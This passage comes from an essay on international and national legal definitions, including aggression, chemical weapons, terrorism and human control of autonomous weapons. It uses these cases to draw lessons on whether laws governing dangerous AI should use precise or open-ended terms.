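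Wilmshurst's account of the next fifteen years shows what a deadlock over a definition looks like in committee. The committee received several drafts in 1953 and decided unanimously not to vote on any of them. A second committee, of nineteen states, met in 1956 and sent the drafts back with a summary of its disagreements. The Assembly then created a third committee only to decide when it would be appropriate to discuss the matter again. It asked governments for their views, received fourteen replies, saw no change of attitude, and adjourned for three years. In 1962 it adjourned for another three years, and in 1965 for two more.

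A fourth committee, of 35 states, started work in 1968. *Defining Aggression* (1972), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that the committee broke up on the eve of its hundredth meeting without carrying out its instructions, and remarks that it is "easier to commit aggression than to define it". In 1974 the committee agreed on a text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 3314.

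Wilmshurst attributes the delay partly to the Cold War. Governments also worried that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading, and some thought a definition would reduce the UN's freedom to make peace.

### What resolution 3314 contains

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) has eight articles. Five of them do most of the work.

- Article 1 is the general clause. Aggression is a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Economic pressure, which some governments had wanted to include, is outside it.
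- Under article 2, the first use of force in contravention of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that suffices unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may still decide that other circumstances matter more, or that the acts were not grave enough.
- Article 3 lists seven kinds of act, from invasion and bombardment to blockade. Item (g) is the sending of armed bands or mercenaries who carry out equally grave acts, or a state's "substantial involvement" in this.
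- Article 4 makes the list open-ended, since the Council may determine that other acts are aggression as well.
- Article 7 protects the right to self-determination of peoples under "colonial and racist regimes or other forms of alien domination". They keep their right "to struggle to that end and to seek and receive support".

Suppose one country's tanks cross another's border. Invasion is the first item on the definition's list, but the list is subject to article 2, so the Council has to ask who used force first and whether that broke the Charter. The invader will claim self-defence, which the Charter allows. The definition doesn't help settle that claim, because article 6 leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged. Even if the Council rejects the claim, it can treat the invasion as too minor to count. An invader that is a permanent member, or has one as an ally, can also expect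 a veto.

Article 2 was itself a compromise. The Soviet Union wanted whoever struck first to be the aggressor, as in 1933. Western governments wanted the Council to consider intentions and circumstances. The final wording includes both first use and circumstances but does not specify how much weight each has.

Negotiators dealt with other disputes in footnotes. Landlocked states wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea. They got a note that nothing in the definition justified blocking such routes, which did not satisfy all of them. Coastal states, which feared that arresting foreign fishing boats might count as an attack on another country's "marine fleets", also got a note.

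Soviet diplomats claimed that the 1974 definition of aggression had deprived aggressors of legal loopholes, and Senegal's representative predicted that none would remain. Julius Stone, an Australian professor of international law, disputed these claims in *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression* (1977). He had been a sceptic since the 1950s, although Ferencz notes in *Paradoxes of a Sharp Legal Mind* (2005) that Stone agreed aggression was the gravest international crime. Stone charged that the governments had agreed only on words. In his view, they had written the old loopholes into the definition, leaving each government free to interpret it in its own way.

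Article 7 is the best evidence for his view. Many African, Asian and communist governments took "struggle" to include armed struggle, and "support" to include weapons. Western governments took both to mean peaceful methods. If a state armed a liberation movement across its border, one side could call that aggression under item (g) and the other could call it assistance protected by article 7. Many governments put their own interpretations on record while adopting the text, which suggests they did not think its meaning was settled.

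The Security Council then hardly used the definition. Its members have called some attacks acts of aggression, such as South Africa's raids on Angola, but Wilmshurst finds that the Council has "rarely if ever" taken the definition as its guide. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council called it a breach of international peace and security, even though invasion is at the top of the definition's list. Because this easier term was enough to allow sanctions and later military force, the Council had no practical need to decide what aggression was.

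### The reply from Nicaragua

Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, spent decades campaigning for a definition of aggression. In *The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression*, he accepted that the UN definition reflected the fears of its time, but saw it as "a tributary of the stream" carrying states towards a safer order. On this view, later courts can use even an imperfect definition.

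One court did use it. In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua sued. The United States claimed it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. A state may use force to defend another only after an "armed attack", so the judges had to decide whether supplying rebels with weapons counted as one.

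The International Court of Justice held in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) that item (g) of the 1974 list reflected customary law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty. A state that sends armed bands across a border can therefore commit an armed attack, if the operation is large enough. But providing only weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, so the American defence failed.

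This is a success for the definition. Item (g) had been one of the hardest points in the negotiations, and the diplomats had reached agreement by narrowing it from organising and supporting armed groups to "sending" them. Twelve years later that verb helped decide a case between two governments. Stone's charge was therefore too sweeping, at least for this item. But it was not entirely wrong, because the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented, arguing that his colleagues had given too little weight to the words "substantial involvement", which the diplomats had also left in.

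The success was limited in other ways. The judges used one item from the list, and they used it to interpret "armed attack" rather than "aggression". The legal status of the rest of the resolution is still controversial. In 2005 the same court found that Uganda had used force unlawfully in the Congo but did not call it "aggression", although the Congo had asked it to and two judges thought the case obvious. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case before the judgment, withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It thought it had a good reading of the law, but it rejected the court's authority to decide the case.

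### From guidance to a crime

The 1974 text was advice to the Security Council about states. A criminal court needs a definition that applies to individuals, and governments still did not have one when they wrote the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 1998. They listed aggression among the court's crimes but barred the court from trying it until they agreed on a definition and the conditions for using it.

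They agreed on both at Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. The definition has three requirements. First, a state must have committed an act of aggression, and the drafters copied the list of seven such acts from 1974. Second, the accused must have been in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action, which limits the crime to leaders. Third, the act must be one that "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the Charter.

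The borderline cases now depend on the word "manifest". In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without the Security Council's authorisation, which its members argued was necessary to stop atrocities in Kosovo. Bombardment is on the list of acts of aggression, and the campaign lasted 78 days, so its scale was considerable. Lawyers who agree on these facts still disagree about whether the purpose changes the character of the act enough to keep the violation from being manifest. At Kampala the United States proposed an agreed understanding that would have protected interventions against mass atrocities, but the other delegations did not accept it. They did agree that none of the three components (character, gravity and scale) is enough by itself. This excludes a grave but tiny incident but leaves open whether two components are enough.

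A working group had finished most of the definition the year before, but governments found it harder to agree on the conditions for using it. The five permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council to decide first whether a state had committed aggression. Most other governments refused to give those five, who were among the most likely defendants, control over the prosecutor. Under the compromise, the Council can refer any situation to the court, but without a referral the court cannot prosecute aggression by the nationals of a non-member state or on a non-member's territory. Members may also opt out. When the members activated the court's jurisdiction over aggression, with effect from July 2018, they narrowed it again by exempting the nationals of members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments.

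The rules for war crimes are much looser, and the court can act if a crime takes place on any member's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused. In July 2025 the members held a special session in New York on a proposal to bring the rules for aggression into line with those for war crimes. A minority that included Britain and France opposed it, and the session ended with a plan to return to the question in 2029. The proposal left the definition of aggression unchanged, and the dispute was over whom the court could try.

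### Who has been tried

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this arrangement. Within a week, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore Russia's "aggression", with five against. The invasion was about as clear a case as there can be, but the ICC could not prosecute it as aggression, because Russia is not a member and can veto a Security Council referral. Korynevych, Senatorova and Shepitko, in *Prosecution of the Crime of Aggression in International and Ukrainian Jurisdiction*, attribute the proposals for another way to prosecute to these limits on the ICC and to the difficulty of amending its statute.

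Ukraine chose a Special Tribunal within the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. Its statute defines the crime much as the Kampala text does. Disputes over other issues delayed the tribunal, including its location and immunity for Vladimir Putin and other Russian leaders (Green, 2025, *Endorsement for special tribunal a major milestone in Ukraine’s fight for accountability*). Ukraine and the Council signed the founding agreement on 25 June 2025. According to Kutielieva (2025), in *Zelenskyy signs documents to ratify agreement on Special Tribunal*, the tribunal may investigate the highest leaders while they are in office but can give verdicts on them only after they leave.

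In May 2026, 36 states and the European Union created the body that will manage the tribunal (Anderson 2026, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”*). Nine states had completed their domestic procedures before Ukraine did so in November (Fakti.bg, *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*). At the end of that month, Ukraine's foreign minister said the tribunal still needed six ratifications to start work (Interfax-Ukraine, *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*). Russia considers the tribunal illegitimate and its decisions irrelevant, according to Radio Svoboda's *Это соглашение*.

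Ukraine's own courts have tried people for aggression, but under an article of the national criminal code that follows the Nuremberg charter and does not limit who can commit the crime. *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* reports that in 2015 a court convicted two men under this article after soldiers caught them transporting a truckload of ammunition. Two years later, other courts acquitted a cook and a man who repaired equipment for armed groups under Russian control, while courts continued to convict ordinary soldiers until 2021.

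On 28 February 2024, Ukraine's Supreme Court set a new test for the crime of aggression. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *The Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court defined the characteristics* (2024) reports that the accused must be able to control or direct political or military actions, or to "significantly influence" political, military, economic or other processes. The court overturned the aggression convictions of two fighters who had fired on Ukrainian positions under orders. Sud.ua's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the court added in May 2026 that people in business can also meet the test.

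The ruling removed a large class of borderline cases within a decade of the first verdict, but some remain. One court sentenced the captain of a cargo ship to 12 years for carrying military equipment and did not consider whether he could influence the war at all. The Ukrainian test is also broader than the Kampala one, since a person can significantly influence a process without directing it.

### Meaning or jurisdiction

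Governments have disagreed about the meaning of "aggression", or which acts the word covers. They have also disagreed about jurisdiction, or who may apply the word to them. A better definition helps only with disputes over meaning.

| Text | Definition | Who could apply it to unwilling leaders |
|---|---|---|
| London conventions, 1933 | Short list, no excuses | Nobody |
| Nuremberg charter, 1945 | None | The victors' tribunal |
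| Resolution 3314, 1974 | General clause and open-ended list | Security Council, subject to veto |
| Kampala amendments, 2010 | Same seven acts, plus "manifest violation" | ICC, mainly through a Council referral |
| Special Tribunal, 2025 | Close to Kampala's | A new court, once enough states ratify |

Of these texts, only the one without a definition has led to a conviction. The most precise one, from 1933, had no court to apply it. This suggests that jurisdiction was the greater obstacle. The invasion of Ukraine is stronger evidence, because most governments agreed to call it aggression and the ICC still could not prosecute it as such. Legal criticism of the Special Tribunal is also mostly about its authority. Kohl (2026), in *Indeterminacy on Trial*, calls the tribunal's legal framework an example of the indeterminacy of international law because it rests both on Ukraine's jurisdiction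 over its own territory and on claims of international justice. Arinze-Onyia (2026), in *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?*, asks what would make such an exceptional court legitimate.

The pessimists can reply that governments disagreed about the meaning of aggression for half a century when nobody was proposing to try their leaders. The committees of the 1950s failed to agree on a definition even though they were only drafting guidance for the Security Council. Governments were divided over wars of liberation, economic pressure and humanitarian intervention because they valued independence, order and human rights differently. A new court would not have changed that, and the intervention in Kosovo would still be a hard case for judges with unlimited jurisdiction.

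But these disputes over meaning were probably so stubborn because of how each government expected the others to use the definition. A state that was arming a liberation movement in 1970 had an obvious interest in how the committee defined "armed bands". Governments also compromised on the wording when it would bind them least. In 1974 they adopted a recommendation that the Council could ignore, and in 2010 they could opt out. The best reading of the record is that governments had some disagreements about meaning, which they could conceal or narrow with enough time, and a disagreement about jurisdiction that they have never resolved.

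The UN's attempt at a general convention on terrorism has followed a similar course. India proposed one in 1996, and a committee soon had most of a definition, which covered unlawfully causing death, serious injury or major damage in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. Since about 2002 the draft has been stuck on a clause about who is exempt. One version leaves the acts of "armed forces" in an armed conflict to the law of war. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference wanted to exempt "the parties" to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation, which would exempt some groups that other governments call terrorists. The negotiators largely agree on what a terrorist does, but not on whether the word applies to a resistance movement or to an army.

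Governments have worked around the lack of a general definition of terrorism by banning particular acts. They have separate treaties on hijacking aircraft, taking hostages, terrorist bombings, financing terrorism and nuclear terrorism, several of them older than India's draft. Prosecutors can already use these treaties.

### What to expect for AI terms

The history of aggression suggests two testable predictions about AI. Rival governments should agree fairly easily on general wording about dangerous AI as long as it creates no duties or each government judges its own conduct. Agreement should become much harder once an outside body could inspect a laboratory or declare a breach, even if the wording stays the same. The draft language on human control of weapons has no legal force, so it is still at the stage where agreement should be fairly easy.

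The hardest disagreements would then probably end up in exceptions, as they did in article 7. A treaty against systems with catastrophic capability might declare that nothing in it affects the right of self-defence. One government could read this as permitting a military programme that its rival considers banned, and both could still sign the treaty.

Narrow bans should also come before general ones. "Catastrophic capability" covers many dangers on which governments' interests differ. By contrast, a ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons covers one act that officials can recognise, and few governments would want their rivals to do it. The terrorism treaties suggest that a set of such bans can be useful even if governments never finish the general definition.

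Some differences between AI and aggression make a definition easier to agree on, and others make it harder. Calling a state an aggressor accuses its leaders of a crime, but a government could admit that a company's model had crossed a capability threshold without confessing to anything, so it has less reason to fight over the word. However, a dangerous capability may be invisible to anyone who cannot test the model, whereas satellites can photograph tanks on a border. Governments would therefore have to argue about the facts as well as the term. AI also changes faster. Invasion and blockade meant much the same in 1974 as in 1933, so diplomats could adjourn for three years and resume work on the same list. If a committee on AI did this, the systems on its list would probably no longer be in use.

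The analogy with aggression is weakest inside a single country. California did not need OpenAI's agreement to define "catastrophic risk", and a developer that dislikes the definition cannot veto a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Ukraine's Supreme Court could also decide who is capable of aggression without asking Russia. National courts and regulators may leave a term vague for other reasons, as the US nuclear regulator did with "adequate protection", but they do not need every party's consent to define it. The prediction of deadlock applies mainly to treaties and to national laws meant to cover developers in another country that refuses to cooperate.

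## The case for leaving the terms open

Some legal philosophers think a precise definition is often the wrong goal, whereas optimists and pessimists both accept the goal and disagree about whether anyone will reach it. These philosophers accept precise rules such as speed limits, but they argue that some duties lose their point when lawmakers reduce them to a measurable threshold.

### What a vague law can do

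Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in his doctoral thesis, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), that lawmakers cannot eliminate vagueness from law. He has since argued that they often shouldn't want to. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Law and Language*, uses traffic law as an example. Legislatures set numerical speed limits, but they also need a general ban on careless driving, because no single measurement can cover all the ways a driver can be careless, such as reading a text message, following too closely or using bald tyres. A legislature that wrote a rule for each of these would still miss other kinds of carelessness.

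Endicott also thinks precision can be arbitrary. English law makes it an offence to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering, but sets no minimum age for leaving a child at home alone. If the limit were 12, courts would convict parents who left a sensible eleven-year-old alone and acquit parents who left a vulnerable thirteen-year-old. The vague offence lets a court consider the child's situation.

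Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, argues that vague laws can guide people, contrary to the usual complaint. His *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law against driving faster than was reasonable. To obey that law, a driver has to look at the road and the traffic and work out a suitable speed. Waldron thinks the law guides the driver's reasoning this way, and respects people's intelligence as much as a fixed limit does. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Deliberation*, adds that uncertainty can be useful because it makes people think about the principle behind a law.

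The same could be true of an AI company. A law that requires ten named tests gives the company's safety staff a reason to stop after the tenth, while under a law that requires "adequate" safeguards they have to ask how their model could do harm.

### Giving evaders no line to approach

Austen Chamberlain feared that governments planning a war would study a definition of aggression and conform to it. Waldron made a similar argument about torture in 2005. In 2002, the US Justice Department had advised the White House that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Waldron thought that demands for a precise definition of torture served people who wanted "something to game, a determinate envelope to push", as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Torture and the Vagueness Paradox* (2006).

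His test is whether someone has a legitimate interest in going up to the limit. A taxpayer does, and may fairly ask exactly how much is deductible, but a husband who asks how hard he can push his wife before it counts as domestic violence has no such interest.

A company whose model finds flaws in software has a good reason to want it to be very capable, because defenders use the same ability to repair those flaws. But a company has no good reason to ask how far it may mislead a regulator about its test results. Waldron's argument therefore supports open wording more strongly for duties of honesty than for capability thresholds.

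Uncertainty also deters only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $2 million from each step towards a dangerous ability, and that the legal limit is equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps. Each step then adds a 10 percent chance of a penalty. If the penalty is $100 million, a step costs $10 million on average, so the developer takes none. It would have taken seven if it had known the limit was at the eighth. If the penalty is $1 million, SB 53's maximum per violation, a step costs only $100,000 on average, so the developer takes all ten. A vague limit can therefore create no safety margin, or a wide one that also prevents some harmless progress.

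When a limit is clear, everyone can see whether a company has crossed it, but a developer can plan around it, for instance by training a model with just less computing power than California's threshold.

### Ambiguity as the price of agreement

Negotiators also have reason to avoid precision because they may not get an agreement otherwise. After the 1967 war, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 242, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories". Israel took it to mean some of them, and Arab governments took it to mean all. A text that settled the question would probably have failed. Egypt and Israel used the resolution as a basis for their 1979 peace treaty, but governments still disagree about what it requires elsewhere.

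In 1955 the US Supreme Court told states to end racial segregation in schools "with all deliberate speed". In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius thinks the Court presumably chose the phrase because it was vague. He is replying to the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who argues that people credit vagueness with the benefits of generality. A general term covers many different things, while a vague one has borderline cases. For example, "any act that kills more than 50 people" is very general but fairly precise. If Sorensen is right, lawmakers can cover unforeseen dangers with broad wording and gain nothing from borderline cases.

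Lanius has a good counterexample in "deliberate speed", which was useful because nobody could name the deadline. The phrase also shows the drawback of vagueness, since in the school year that began eight years after the Supreme Court used it, only about 1 percent of black pupils in the former Confederate states attended school with white pupils.

The UN wording on weapons, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", may have survived because it uses the same technique. It combines "control", the word campaigners want, with "judgement", the word in the Pentagon's policy.

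### An open norm with a list attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines an open norm with a list of specific chemicals. The norm covers any toxic chemical, which the treaty defines as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research on protection, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A government with tonnes of nerve agent, for example, cannot credibly claim to be doing medical research. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, confirms that the rule applies even to chemicals the treaty does not list.

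The list consists of three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. A Canadian parliamentary bill that reproduces the treaty's annex includes the warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals, of which a country may hold no more than one tonne in total.

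In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. The Skripals survived. But Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

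No Novichok was then on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but the convention still covered the agent because putting a nerve agent on a door handle or in a perfume bottle serves no permitted purpose. Russia denied responsibility, and its defence did not rely on the agent being unlisted.

But the norm had not led anyone to declare Novichoks or allowed inspectors to count them, because routine checks require named chemicals. Governments had known about the agents for years but avoided naming them. Koblentz explains in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* that officials feared having to regulate the ingredients, which could have burdened the chemical industry, and that listing the agents might also have helped enemies make them.

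The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a listing in October 2018. The OPCW's executive council approved it by consensus in January 2019, although the Arms Control Association says Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. Russia then objected, but the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that it changed its position after other governments accepted its proposal to list more chemicals. The members adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, the first change to the schedules in the treaty's history. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* says the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

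The new entries were incomplete within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been another Novichok. The norm covered this agent too, although the schedules still did not list its type.

Chlorine shows why the list could not replace the norm, however often governments updated it. Waterworks and factories use huge quantities of chlorine, so applying Schedule 1's limits to it would make no sense. But it is still a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains in discussing the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria.

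The treaty is also deliberately vague in places. It permits "law enforcement" as a purpose, but the negotiators left the term undefined. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed about whether this counted as law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members voted, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement does not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They could settle the question because the treaty, unlike resolution 242, had given them a place to vote on it.

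### The same design for AI

A law on dangerous AI could copy this structure. An open norm would forbid developers from releasing a model that creates an unacceptable risk of mass harm by any route. A separate list would name known dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and require specific tests and reports for each.

The list would quickly become outdated. In the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the new schedules, OpenAI published its first three GPT models. A national regulator could act faster than a treaty body with more than 190 members, but it would still have to recognise a danger before listing it. California's definition of catastrophic risk has this weakness because it covers harm only if the model causes it in one of a few listed ways. If power grid operators followed a model's bad advice and caused $1 billion in damage, the event might not qualify. OpenAI's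 Critical threshold is more open because it covers unprecedented routes to harm.

A detailed public list could also be dangerous, as it was with Novichoks. A test specific enough to show whether a model can help with a particular weapon may reveal which steps matter.

The chemical treaty is an imperfect model, though, because its norm depends on purpose. A waterworks and an army may hold the same chlorine, and whether the treaty permits it depends on what they intend to do with it. A purpose test would clear almost every AI developer, because a company that releases a chatbot nearly always has a permitted purpose. The danger comes from what other people do with the model or what the model does unexpectedly. An AI norm would have to depend on whether a risk is acceptable or a safeguard adequate, which is much vaguer. In Sorensen's terms, the chemical norm succeeds mostly because it is general,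 while an AI norm would have to be both general and vague.

### Can people obey a law they have to interpret?

Lawrence Burr, an English farmer, put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, but in *Garner v Burr* (1951) the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle, because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. Burr could fairly have complained that he had no warning the law would be read this way.

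The fair-notice objection is that people cannot comply with a law if they cannot foresee what it covers. US courts treat fair notice as a constitutional principle. *Vagueness*, a legal encyclopedia entry, quotes the Supreme Court's 1926 test, under which a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a 1972 case in which the Court added that vague laws allow officials to apply them arbitrarily. The Court still upheld the law in that case, a ban on noise that disrupted schools, because the law's purpose made its meaning clear enough.

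Defenders of open norms can reply that drafters cannot avoid the problem by choosing plainer words, since "vehicle" is about as plain as legal language gets. They can add that how much notice is fair depends on who needs it. *Statutory Clarity* quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter as writing that fairness here "depends on the subject matter", and Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes how US courts demand more precision in some contexts than in others. In 1982 the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. A frontier AI company with a legal department is much better placed to do this than Burr was.

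This reply doesn't answer one form of the objection. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that most of the laws the Supreme Court has struck down as vague required people to conform to facts they could not know or norms they could not discover. Developers often can't know before training what a model will be able to do. A law that punished them for creating a dangerous ability would be unfair in the same way, however precisely it defined the ability. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring things developers control, such as testing the model and restricting access once a test gives cause for concern.

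Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, also concedes that open norms work worst where the people subject to a norm and the officials enforcing it are likely to apply it differently. In the 1990s, Montana had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law much like Ohio's. A driver convicted for doing 85 miles per hour appealed, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the speed provision. The officer who stopped him had given no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. AI companies and regulators probably differ more than drivers and police do, since the companies profit from deciding that a risk is acceptable.

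### Who fills the gap?

The most serious objection in practice is that the stronger party will fill an open term with its own reading. Waldron uses the torture memorandum to show the harm that definitions can do, but it supports this objection at least as well. The US statute required pain to be "severe" without defining the word, and the government's lawyers wrote a definition that suited their client. Southern school boards likewise decided for themselves what "deliberate speed" meant. A company that writes and applies its own safety framework has the same opportunity.

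Defenders of open terms reply that precise words would not have helped without someone to enforce them. The Soviet Union signed a very precise definition of aggression in 1933 and then invaded its neighbours. On this view, the stronger party is restrained by an independent body with the power to reject its reading. This seems right, but it means the case for open terms depends on such a body existing. In California, a court might eventually play that role, but a weapons treaty might not create a body that could.

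Vague terms require the most caution in criminal law, because someone who misjudges what they cover can go to prison. The Supreme Court has struck down vague criminal provisions, including part of a federal sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Even the chemical treaty's successful norm caused trouble when prosecutors used it. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The wording of the law that implements the treaty covered almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under it. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Most of the justices reasoned that Congress had not clearly intended the law to treat ordinary local crimes as chemical warfare.

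Lawmakers could keep open terms in the civil duties of large AI companies and write narrower criminal offences for individuals, such as knowingly falsifying the results of a safety test. An engineer could then know which acts would lead to prison, even while the company and its regulator still disagreed about what counts as an acceptable risk.

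## Is the quarrel over human control about meaning or about being bound?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons help separate disputes over what a term means from refusals to be bound by it. In September 2026, governments agreed by consensus on a text about human control over such weapons. In November, within twelve weeks, the same governments again needed consensus and could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on that text.

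### Thirteen years of wording

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that the law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In a paper that November, it said the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, take a positive step to start the attack, and be accountable for the result. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer points to a target would not be in meaningful control.

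Governments first agreed on human responsibility, which is a weaker requirement than human control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can steer or stop after launch. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the talks take place, endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, people keep responsibility for decisions to use the weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use is lawful. At their 2021 review conference, the members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and did little more than reaffirm the principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

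From 2024 the UN expert group, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a longer draft in stages. The November 2024 version already treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The hard question was when people have to exercise it, and in 2025 the chair asked governments whether the law always requires human control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether control can be indirect and come earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

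By the last session, in 2026, many participants had moved closer together on what human control means. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate, even the ICRC, which was urging governments to negotiate a treaty, accepted that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It reads the law as requiring people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This is progress on meaning because it answers the question the chair had asked the year before.

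### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, the Pentagon has used its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise that level of judgment.

A commander can exercise judgement over an attack without controlling all of it. Suppose a commander studies a map, checks that no civilians live in an area, and launches a drone that will attack any tank it finds there. The commander has exercised judgement, but if the drone then loses its radio link, the commander has no control over it for the rest of the flight. It is doubtful whether the attack satisfies Article 36's phrase, but it can satisfy the Pentagon's if the judgement at launch was good enough.

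"Appropriate" is also more flexible than "meaningful". US diplomats told the expert group in 2018 that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. A gun that defends a ship against missiles must fire within seconds, so a sailor can do little more than switch it on and watch. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate mainly through a review, in which senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon therefore writes and applies its own standard, much as OpenAI does with its Critical threshold.

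In the last session the chair changed the expert group's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to "control and human judgement". "Human" had described both nouns, but now it describes only judgement. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs. On that view, a timer or a software limit can count as control. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new order only because the rest of the draft made clear that humans exercise control.

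### What changed between December and September

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows where the negotiations stood on 18 December 2025. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, though the diplomats stopped the clock that evening and finished early the next morning. In den Bosch explained most of the late changes when he introduced a redraft on 3 September, and he later summarised the adopted report for the review conference's preparatory committee. UN transcripts cover both meetings. Human Rights Watch listed what the final version had lost.

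| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Still depends on what the weapon can do, with more detail on who chose the targets |
| Name of the requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant, unless a human intervenes | "Material" replaces words such as "substantially" |
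| Understanding of the weapon | States ensure that people understand its abilities and limits | States ensure that people can understand its use and likely effects |
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Design and development | States take the rules into account at these stages | Deleted |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |

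The December draft had one phrase in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. The phrase limited the description of an autonomous weapon to the scope of the CCW. In den Bosch's summary of the final report places the description "within the framework of the CCW", so the cautious governments seem to have won that point.

Some changes were about meaning. In den Bosch replaced "substantially" because he thought it had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". But its replacement, "material", is also a word of degree, and California's definition of catastrophic risk also uses it. Two lawyers who disagreed about whether a drone had substantially changed its mission would probably also disagree about whether the change was material.

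In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons over its binding force, not its meaning. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but did not block the text over it.

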